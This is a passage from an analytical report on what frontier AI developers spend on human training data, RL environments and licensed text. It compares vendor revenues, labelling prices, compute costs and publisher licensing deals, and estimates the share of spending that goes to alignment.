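Surge AI is probably the second largest. Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, started it in 2020 with "a couple million" dollars of savings, according to Contrary Research. Forbes put its 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion, and Chen said it had been profitable almost from the first day. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, but that figure is less well supported.

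Scale AI was better known than Surge AI but smaller, with revenue of $870 million in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise*, which cites Reuters. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale at a valuation of nearly $29 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Customers then left, and Reuters' *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (2025) reported that Surge hoped to profit from the exodus. A vendor learns from each order what the customer wants its next model to do, and few developers would want a rival to own nearly half of a company with that information.

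| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Actual, gross |
| Mercor | $3 billion | End of October 2026 | Annualized, gross, estimated |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Full year, weakly sourced |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Full year, reported |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Full year, reported |

The figures for Surge and Scale are probably gross as well, since both companies sell finished work and pay the workers themselves. The figures in the column cover different periods, so adding them up would be a mistake.

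Handshake AI, micro1, Turing and Snorkel AI compete for the same budgets. They are private companies, so they don't have to publish their accounts. Handshake AI finds projects for students, graduates and professionals, and employs about 800 experts full time, according to 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Fortune in 2024 that corporate customers can spend millions of dollars.

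New vendors appear quickly. Researchers told The Information that a few contracts can take a start-up from nothing to $10 million in annualized revenue, though its reporter doubted that such companies have any lasting defence against competitors. AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*, but a valuation reflects investors' hopes and is weak evidence of what the company sells. Palazzolo, also of The Information, notes that customers have cut their data spending from time to time and that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets one year.

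### What an RL environment costs

RL environments are the most elaborate product that vendors sell, though some are fairly simple. If the task is to enter invoices in an expenses system, software can check the amounts and dates. 虎嗅 also describes a harder task, in which a boss asks only for a meeting with someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to work out from messages and calendars whom he means and when both are free.

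For that task the vendor builds a working mailbox, calendar and booking system for an imaginary company. When the model sends an email, the rest of the system has to respond. The system must reset before each new attempt, and it may have to handle thousands of attempts at once without mixing their data. Experts also write a rubric, because a message marked "sent" may have gone to the wrong person or lacked an attachment. To make the company convincing, some vendors buy the records of real companies that have failed. Humanlaya, a Chinese vendor, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 staff at their peak.

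Contracts with start-ups that sell expert data and environments range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to The Information. Anthropic has tried many such suppliers. At some labs, individual teams or even researchers make their own deals, whereas OpenAI has a central data team.

Prices per item are harder to find. The closest figures come from China, where people in the trade told 虎嗅 that a record of real user behaviour sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440, at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar), and a workplace task with its full sequence of actions for about 10,000 yuan ($1,470). An order for 10,000 user-behaviour records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

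An experiment by Mercor offers a way to estimate what such an order might buy. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. If each training task had cost $1,470, the set would have cost $2.8 million, or about $250,000 per percentage point gained, excluding the cost of computing.

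Much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a vendor spends $300,000 on a copy of an office system. Spread over 100 tasks, that adds $3,000 to the cost of each, and spread over 3,000 tasks it adds $100. Selling the package to three developers would cut both figures to a third. A vendor therefore has good reason to reuse environments, and a developer that insists on exclusive use has to pay extra.

The largest sum anyone has linked to this market comes from a September 2025 report in The Information that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $1,470 each, $1 billion would buy about 680,000 tasks. The report is evidence of what Anthropic thought environments might be worth to it, not of what it later spent.

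### Chinese buyers and Chinese vendors

Forbes reported on August 5, 2026, that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. According to EconoTimes and the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got this estimate from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The entrepreneurs stand to gain if investors think the market is large. The estimate covers all kinds of data labelling and does not give a separate amount for RL environments.

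The evidence that data vendors sell to Chinese laboratories is stronger than the evidence for the size of that trade. On November 11 the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese laboratories: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence was stronger for some companies than for others. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

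The founders of two rivals, micro1 and Scale, have criticised Mercor for these sales, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, which draws on Forbes. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said that they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and he denied that Mercor helps them copy American models. Roko's Basilisk had put the share at about 2% for the second quarter. Even at Mercor's October pace, 1% of revenue would be $30 million a year, or 6% of the $500 million. If Forbes's figure is right, other vendors supply nearly all of it. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and to seek Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

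China has its own vendors, which are about six months to a year behind the American ones. In September 2026, UniPat was less than a year old and reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba rumoured to be the lead investor. The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a vendor with $30 million in orders. Its valuation was 33 times its orders, while Mercor's is about seven times its annualized revenue.

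虎嗅 estimates China's entire core budget for advanced training data at between one and two billion yuan, or less than $300 million. That conflicts with the estimate of $500 million a year for American vendors alone. The two estimates may cover different things (the Chinese one may exclude foreign suppliers, for example), or one of them may be wrong. Neither is reliable enough to use in calculating what Chinese developers spend.

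### What quality costs

Intermediaries can take most of what a buyer pays for data. 虎嗅 describes a five-million-yuan ($740,000) order from a Beijing developer for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan each. The first contractor passed the work to a second at 30 yuan an item, and the second passed it on at 12 to 15 yuan to campus agents and organisers of part-time work. They paid students 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, which is 3 to 6% of the developer's price. At Mercor, workers receive about two thirds of what the client pays.

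Developers typically check only 3 to 5% of what they receive. The contractors knew this, so they prepared the first 5% of the items carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. This works only if the buyer checks the first items, since about 95% of a random sample would be script-filled. If only one item in twenty is usable, a price of 50 yuan per item becomes 1,000 yuan per usable item, not counting the cost of finding the usable ones. The cheaper records of real user behaviour cost the same amount.

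A careful buyer pays for quality in advance. Let w be the price of one judgment, n the number of people who judge each item independently, r the cost of a reviewer and a the share of items that pass. Then

cost per usable item = (n × w + r) / a

The $3.75 comparison from the first table costs $17.81, nearly five times as much, with three judges, a reviewer paid $3 per item and one item in five rejected. The extra judgments show where people disagree, which may mean that someone was careless or that the question has no clear answer. Vetting annotators adds to the cost. Mahapatra says that being a good Python programmer is no longer enough for Mercor, which now wants to see candidates connect real business systems and get different tools to work together.

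Mistakes in graders are especially harmful because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, after checking 138 of them and finding serious faults in 59.4%. That test was public, and a private training set may have had much less scrutiny.

Some of what vendors sell as expert work comes from other models. Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on post-training, writes that apart from a few leading companies, the many small start-ups sell almost only synthetic data, which a person may glance at before delivery. Others run leading models in bulk, collect their written reasoning, tidy it up and sell it as premium data. A developer's spending on "human data" can therefore overstate how much human judgment it has bought.

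Chinese buyers have started running ablations, experiments that train the same model with and without a vendor's data to see whether the data helps, and they blacklist suppliers whose data fails. This is a better test than reading samples, but it uses computing time, and the results may not carry over to other laboratories. Vendors say that one laboratory will praise a dataset that another finds useless. Buyers also waste money. A purchasing manager told 虎嗅 that rich companies had approved large budgets for chips and data, found the best chips hard to get, and thought buying more data could at least do no harm. Some suppliers reportedly promised shares to the people who choose vendors.

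### Breaches and labour disputes

Companies that hire a vendor also trust it with secrets. In March 2026, intruders broke into Mercor through software it obtained from someone else, a method known as a supply-chain attack. 虎嗅 reports that four terabytes of data leaked and that class-action lawsuits followed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July, according to 茄子. Mercor kept growing nonetheless, and that July it bought Deeptune, a maker of RL environments that Mercor's chief executive had backed (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

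Surge had a smaller leak of two internal documents in July 2025. One contained guidelines on training and safety, and the other listed websites that contractors training Anthropic's models could and could not use. The encyclopaedia entry *Surge AI* mentions both documents, as well as complaints that the company cancels annotators' accounts without explanation.

The main legal dispute is over whether annotators are employees. A class action filed against Surge in May 2025 alleges that it "deliberately" misclassified them as independent contractors, denying them benefits and part of their wages. Scale faces similar claims in California. The outcome could also decide whether annotators' unpaid hours count as work. If the plaintiffs win, vendors may have to pay for overtime, benefits and payroll taxes, and would probably pass some of the cost on to developers. For a vendor that divides revenue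 as Mercor does, a 20% rise in labour costs would raise the price developers pay by about 13% if the vendor passed on the full increase and added no further margin.

### How much of this buys capability?

Most of the training data on sale seems to be for economically valuable work, judging by what vendors advertise and what developers ask for. OpenAI built GDPval, its test of professional skills, by choosing the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and then 44 occupations within them. 虎嗅 describes OpenAI and Anthropic as working through fields in order of economic value, including finance, law, cybersecurity and science. Tencent went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul looking for similar data, covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI, according to Roko's Basilisk. Vendors also showcase this kind of work. UniPat's SaaS-Bench, for example, has models complete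 106 jobs in 23 pieces of business software.

Mercor estimates that the leading laboratories have obtained only 2 to 5% of the data they need. As a seller of that data, Mercor has a financial interest in the claim, but it does show that the company expects to grow by supplying data for the many professions that models can't yet do well.

Developers buy some data mainly for safety. The Kenyan annotators' labels trained a filter for toxic text, and Surge's leaked guidelines covered safety. But no vendor publishes the share of its revenue that comes from such work, and that share can't be calculated from the product mix alone. Single items can also serve both purposes, as the physician's advice on combining drugs did. If two of the 22 conditions in a medical rubric reward honesty or caution, the developer pays little more for all 22 than it would for the other 20.

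## How much of a developer's budget goes on human data?

Data vendors take in billions of dollars a year, but their customers also spend billions on computing, salaries and running models for users. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the marginal compute cost of leading models. That cost covers only the computing for the final training run, not failed runs, research or investment in hardware.

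For the data side of the ratio, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated revenue of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For the computing side, they added up reported training costs for leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They conclude that human data is now the main marginal cost of training a frontier model and will hold back AI progress if the trend continues.

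### MiniMax-M1 and SkyRL-SQL

Zhu and Kang support the estimate with two models whose makers published both the computing cost and the amount of data. MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, which used about 140,000 samples for its reinforcement learning and spent about $500,000 on computing. Zhu and Kang assume that each sample would cost $100 if a person had labelled it:

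140,000 × $100 = $14 million

$14 million / $500,000 = 28

SkyRL-SQL, a much smaller project, trained a model to turn questions into database queries, using 600 annotated examples and $360 of computing. Zhu and Kang estimate that the annotations cost about $60,000, again at $100 each, or 167 times as much as the computing. If their prices are ten times too high, the data still cost about 3 times as much as the computing for the larger project and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

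The $14 million is an imputed price. MiniMax did not report paying it and probably paid far less. According to its technical report, about 53,000 of the samples were logic puzzles generated by software, and the mathematics problems came from public sources and competitions. But if people had made all the samples, the data would still have cost more than the computing at any price above $3.57 a sample for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL.

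A bigger problem is that the computing figures leave out pretraining. MiniMax's $500,000 paid only for reinforcement learning. Before that, the company took a model it had already pretrained and trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's cost of $377 per billion tokens, that extra training would have cost $2.8 million. Adding that brings the ratio down from 28 to about 4. The SkyRL-SQL team started from a model that Alibaba had pretrained and released for free.

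Data dominates the budget of someone who adapts an existing model. In *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024), Alex Ratner of Snorkel AI says that data tasks can take up 80% of corporate customers' time and AI budget. Ratner sells help with those tasks, but the figure is plausible for a company that buys little computing.

Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, that frontier developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task, compared with less than $4 per sample for MiniMax-M1. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. The environment costs extra, about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website and perhaps $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Spread over 200 tasks, that adds $100 to $1,500 to each. The data then costs $300 to $3,500 per task, or 0.13 to 1.5 times as much as the computing.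 Exclusive rights would raise the ratio, since two founders of environment companies said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much.

### What the 3.1 ratio leaves out

Zhu and Kang divide vendors' total revenue by the cost of a few successful training runs. That revenue comes from many customers, and each customer may use the data for several models, including experiments it never releases. Scale also labelled data for carmakers and the American government.

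They say openly that they use marginal costs, which is defensible if the question is what one more model would cost. But a developer has to run new experiments for each new model, so experiments are part of that cost. Data can be reused, and OpenAI cut the time it needed for alignment partly by reusing old data.

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI show how much spending is left out when only a model's final training run is counted. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024. GPT-4o's final run took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that run cost between $14 million and $69 million, or at most 1.4% of the $5 billion. GPT-4.5 would have cost about $430 million at the same rent, based on the centre of Epoch's ranges, roughly 70,000 chips running for about 127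 days. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in 2025, so a count of models released in 2024 would leave it out.

The data figure in the ratio may also be too low. Zhu and Kang quote a report that Scale's 2024 revenue was about $870 million, but SemiAnalysis puts it above $1.4 billion. Vendor revenue also excludes what developers pay annotators they hire directly, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been moving more of this work in-house.

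The ratio is still wrong after these corrections. Scale and Surge together took in between $2.1 billion and $2.6 billion in 2024, depending on which figure for Scale is right. That revenue, from all their customers, was 41 to 52% of what OpenAI alone spent on R&D computing.

Zhu and Kang's growth figures are weaker still. They report that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They say the first figure is "largely driven by Mercor", whose annualized revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The 88-fold figure also cannot describe the whole market. Dividing the $2.1 billion by 88 gives $24 million for Scale and Surge combined in 2023, which is implausibly low because Scale had been selling labelled data since 2016. The figure may be an average of separate companies' growth rates, which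 one very fast-growing start-up would dominate.

### The ratio against all research computing

Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The breakdown has no category for data at any of the three, but each company's spending on data can't exceed what remains after computing costs.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
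|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included above | 86 | 48 |
| Staff and other, divided by R&D computing | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Even if Anthropic had paid no salaries or rent in 2025 and had spent the entire $2.9 billion on human data, data would have cost only 71% as much as R&D computing. Under the same unrealistic assumption, data would also have cost less than R&D computing at MiniMax and Z.ai. Excluding salaries, MiniMax could have spent at most $86 million on data, or 27% of its expenses, and Z.ai at most $48 million, or 15%.

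The two Chinese companies' figures come from the documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because Epoch took them from reports of the company's projections in December 2025. Those reports put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion, and Epoch assumes that this was all computing. If some of it was data, the limit of 0.71 is too low. Even if the company paid no salaries, about $600 million of the $4.1 billion would have to be data for spending on data to match spending on computing, at $3.5 billion each.

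Vendor revenue again gives a more realistic ratio for 2025. Surge and Mercor took in about $1.8 billion between them, if the weakly sourced figure for Surge is right. Barber and Denain's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $9.5 billion on R&D computing that year. Anthropic's $4.1 billion brings the total to $13.6 billion, so the two vendors' revenue was about 13% of what the two developers spent on R&D computing. Including other vendors would raise the percentage, and including computing spending by Google, Meta and xAI would lower it.

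### What the accounts and forecasts disclose

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives better figures for the following year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that this loss came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose and that Anthropic's cash flow was positive, so the loss does not show how much Anthropic spent.

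None of these totals lists human data separately. All foundation model makers together paid Mercor about $559 million in those six months, based on the revenue 茄子 reports. That equals 6% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense, which also includes the cost of serving customers. The $1 billion a year that Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending on RL environments would also be about 6% of that expense if it continued at the same pace.

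*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which were leaked to Zitron. The published figures cover the cost of revenue, R&D, marketing and administration, but don't list data separately. R&D cost $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, most likely for training models. That left at most $8.6 billion for data, research salaries and all other R&D, so data must have cost less than computing at OpenAI too.

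OpenAI's leaked forecasts are the only figures here that a developer itself has attached to data, and they changed direction within a year:

| Date of report | Forecast for data | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $500 million, probably for 2024 | $200 million a year towards 2030 |
| October 2025 | $1 billion for 2025 | $8 billion in 2030 |

The $14 billion loss in the first forecast comes from Weinberg (2024), *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, which The Information published on October 9, 2024. The forecast is easy to misdate because PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* presents it as new and says that data will cost $500 million "this year". The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* gives other matching details, including a cash burn of $340 million in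 the first half of 2024. It presents the fall in data costs as a sign that OpenAI would rely less on outside sources.

A year later, ForkLog's *Office AI* reported a forecast from The Information that covers experts and RL environments. Its 2030 figure is 40 times higher than the first forecast's. The categories may not match, because "training data" in 2024 could have included licensed archives, which "experts and RL environments" would exclude. Still, between the two forecasts, developers began to train models on office work and needed professionals to design the tasks, which fits the reversal.

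In 2024, $500 million would have been 6.4% of OpenAI's R&D expense and 4% of its total costs. In 2025, $1 billion would have been 5.2% of R&D expense and 2.9% of total costs. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI forecast spending $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. Even the $8 billion is only 5% of that average. These are all plans that reached the press second-hand, and OpenAI may have spent more or less.

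### What InstructGPT's alignment cost

The figures so far cover human data of every kind, most of which teaches models to do paid work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, an old but well-documented case of data collected for alignment.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, after testing how well applicants recognised sensitive content and whether their judgments matched the researchers'. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst.

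Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 of them. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, so the 33,000 rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million. OpenAI used these comparisons for RLHF, which took 31,000 more prompts but no more human labels.

Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, training on the demonstrations took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together equal 1.8% of the pretraining compute.

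The InstructGPT paper doesn't give a price for the data, but the generalist rates in the previous section allow a rough estimate. At $22.50 each, 13,000 demonstrations would cost about $290,000. If a ranking takes 15 minutes and the vendor charges $45 an hour, 33,000 rankings would cost about $370,000. The total of $660,000 is 14% of the $4.6 million that Lambda, a cloud-computing company, estimated for GPT-3's training run. It would be a smaller share of the whole project's cost, which includes staff and experiments. Leike's guess of 5 to 20% of development cost covered engineers as well as data.

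For that money, OpenAI got the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which evaluators preferred to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. As Leike reported, they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. The test favoured InstructGPT somewhat, since most prompts came from customers already using early versions of it.

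The training also made InstructGPT score lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text into the training raised its HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but it still scored lower on the other three. The 60 petaflop/s-days include the compute used on this added text.

It is not obvious how much of the data counts as alignment, even though alignment was the paper's purpose. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, and reversed the order for the final evaluations. A company with no interest in safety would have wanted most of the same labels, because they made GPT-3 into a product.

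### Pricing Llama 2's comparisons

A year later Meta collected far more. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons and 27,540 demonstrations. For each comparison, annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and marked how much better it was. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different instructions, but reports one total for both.

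Meta does not say what it paid for each comparison, so the table uses three prices. The lowest is for five minutes of work at $12.50 an hour, the rate Sama charged OpenAI for its Kenyan annotators. The middle price is for five minutes of a generalist's time at recent rates, and the highest adds the cost of two more judges, a reviewer and rejected work. The final pretraining runs for all sizes of Llama 2 took 3.3 million A100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour.

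| Price per comparison | All comparisons | Multiple of final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| $1.04 | $1.5 million | 0.3 |
| $3.75 | $5.3 million | 1.1 |
| $17.81 | $25.3 million | 5.1 |

The demonstrations would add about $0.6 million at $22.50 each. At the middle price, the comparisons cost about as much as the training runs, and at the highest price Llama 2's ratio would exceed Zhu and Kang's 3.1. Their claim holds up reasonably well for a model like this one, with many purchased labels and a cheap training run, if only marginal costs are compared.

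Llama 2 cost Meta much more than the final runs alone. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs accounted for roughly a tenth of R&D computing. If staff, experiments and computing for Llama 2 cost ten times as much as the final runs, or $50 million, the comparisons made up 2.9% of the total at the lowest price, 9.6% at the middle price and 34% at the highest.

### The alignment share

The last step is to decide how much of the human data to count as alignment. As set out earlier, safety-only data always counts, and dual-purpose data counts in full, by half or not at all. None of the developers' figures separates safety-only data, so the table is based on the assumption that it makes up a tenth of the total. That is close to the share in the medical rubric, where two of 22 conditions reward honesty or caution.

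| Case and total cost | All dual-purpose data counts | Half counts | None counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, all costs | 4.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, 2024, R&D only | 6.4% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025, all costs | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, 2025, R&D only | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, $1.04 a comparison | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 2, $3.75 a comparison | 9.6% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
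| Llama 2, $17.81 a comparison | 34% | 18% | 3.4% |

The R&D rows are the fairer measure of the cost of developing an aligned model, because OpenAI's total also includes advertising and the computing used to answer users' questions. Alignment data therefore makes up about 5 to 6% of a frontier developer's development costs if all the human data counts, about 3% if half of the dual-purpose data does, and about half a percent if only safety data does. The share can be much higher for a cheaper model whose maker pays for careful labels, as the Llama 2 rows show.

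The right-hand column depends entirely on the assumption that a tenth of human data is for safety alone. That share may be too low for Llama 2, since Meta collected safety data separately, and too high for OpenAI in 2025, given the demand for lawyers and software engineers. If a quarter of OpenAI's human data were for safety alone, the strict share of R&D would still be only 1.3% in 2025 and 1.6% in 2024.

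## What does licensed text cost?

Developers also pay for text that already exists. In the few deals where a per-word price can be calculated, they paid from about 12 cents to $71 per thousand words. The range is wide partly because some deals include much more than training rights. It is unclear how much of this text developers are legally required to pay for.

### What a licence buys

OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) announces a contract that combines several rights and services. OpenAI receives new and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, The Times and other News Corp titles, and may display them in its answers. It may also use them "to enhance its products", a phrase broad enough to include training. News Corp also contributes journalistic expertise. The announcement gives no price.

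Some licences have little to do with training. Anthropic reportedly pays the Associated Press for live election results in Claude, its first payment to a news publisher (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). Until then it had relied on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026) reports that Meta can use the broadcaster's old and new articles both to train its search tools and to answer users' questions.

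A licence can also keep the buyer out of court. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the two reached a commercial agreement in May 2026. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public-relations site's tracker, records that deal and quotes News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, as saying of companies that won't pay, "we'll sue you". A developer that sees a 10% chance of losing $1 billion in court should be willing to pay up to $100 million to remove the risk, even if the text doesn't improve its models.

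The total value of a deal therefore overstates the price of training rights. Under its contract with the German publisher Axel Springer, OpenAI makes a one-off payment for training and pays a larger fee for an annual licence, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, which draws on the Financial Times. Training therefore accounts for less than half the price. If News Corp's contract divides the same way, less than $125 million of its reported $250 million is for training.

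### Deals with known prices

Everything-PR lists more than 40 deals but gives prices for only about one in five. Most of those prices come from press reports that the companies haven't confirmed.

HarperCollins, a News Corp business outside the OpenAI agreement, made the deal closest to a pure training licence. In November 2024 it offered nonfiction writers $2,500 each, half of a $5,000 fee, for the use of selected books in training for three years. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. Amazon's agreement with The New York Times also covers training. The Columbia Journalism Review puts the payment at $20 million to $25 million a year, and PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing* puts it at almost 1% of the newspaper's 2024 revenue.

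| Seller and buyer | Date | Reported price | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | $250 million or more in total | Five years | Everything-PR |
| Reddit, Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Not stated | Everything-PR |
| The New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Multi-year | CJR |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book | Three years | Bloomberg and other press reports |
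| Dotdash Meredith, OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Not stated | Media and the Machine |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year | Three years | Everything-PR |
| Financial Times, OpenAI | April 2024 | $5 million to $10 million a year | Multi-year | Everything-PR |
| Taylor & Francis, Microsoft | 2024 | More than $10 million, then recurring fees | To 2027 | Media and the Machine |

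In 2026 Meta became a large buyer and smaller publishers began to sell. The most recent deal is Condé Nast's multi-year agreement with Meta, which Davies (2026) reported on November 30 in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

| Month in 2026 | Seller and buyer | Reported price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | News Corp, Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles, for the chatbot and for training |
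| June | 17 publishers, Snowflake | Six figures | Articles for companies' AI agents |
| July | Newsmax, Meta | Undisclosed | Archive and new articles |
| September | Times of India's publisher, OpenAI | About $5 million a year, unconfirmed | Not stated |
| September | Indian Express Group, OpenAI | About $3 million a year, unconfirmed | Not stated |
| October | More than 400 publications, Google | Undisclosed | Extra rights for Google's AI features |
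| November | Associated Press, Anthropic | Undisclosed, and neither side has confirmed the deal | Live election results |
| November | LVMH's media division and Groupe Figaro, OpenAI | Undisclosed | French newspapers and magazines |
| November | Condé Nast, Meta | Undisclosed | Not stated |

These lists leave out private agreements. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91 public deals by June 2026 and quotes a former Meta dealmaker who guesses there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one. The known prices come mostly from large, famous sellers, so they are probably higher than what a typical publisher gets.

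OpenAI's six deals with known prices total $92 million to $97 million a year, about 0.5% of its R&D expense in 2025. Media Minute cites estimates of as much as $500 million a year, or 2.6%. That upper figure looks high because the six deals already include the largest publisher deal on record.

### Prices per thousand words

Sellers rarely publish how much text they are selling, so calculating a unit price usually requires assuming a volume. Reddit reported more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments in its 2024 share prospectus. If they average 30 words each, they contain about 510 billion words.

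The New York Times and other publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works in their lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). A newspaper archive of that size would hold roughly 8.6 billion words, assuming 800 words an article. The table applies the highest reported price of the Amazon deal to this hypothetical archive.

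| Text | Assumed size | Price | Per thousand words | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, one year | 510 billion words | $60 million | $0.12 | $88 |
| Large newspaper archive, one year | 8.6 billion words | $25 million | $2.89 | $2,170 |
| HarperCollins book, three years | 70,000 words | $5,000 | $71 | $53,600 |

The Reddit and newspaper prices include live access, so training rights alone would cost less. The newspaper price is close to the $2.14 per thousand words that Kandpal and Raffel estimate for writing new text, but it covers only a year's access.

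Even at Reddit's 12 cents, a one-year licence for all of DeepSeek-V3's training text would cost $1.3 billion, about 235 times the cost of the training run. At these prices, a developer could license part of a corpus but not all of it.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The best-known price for books comes from a lawsuit that the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson brought against Anthropic in 2024. According to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

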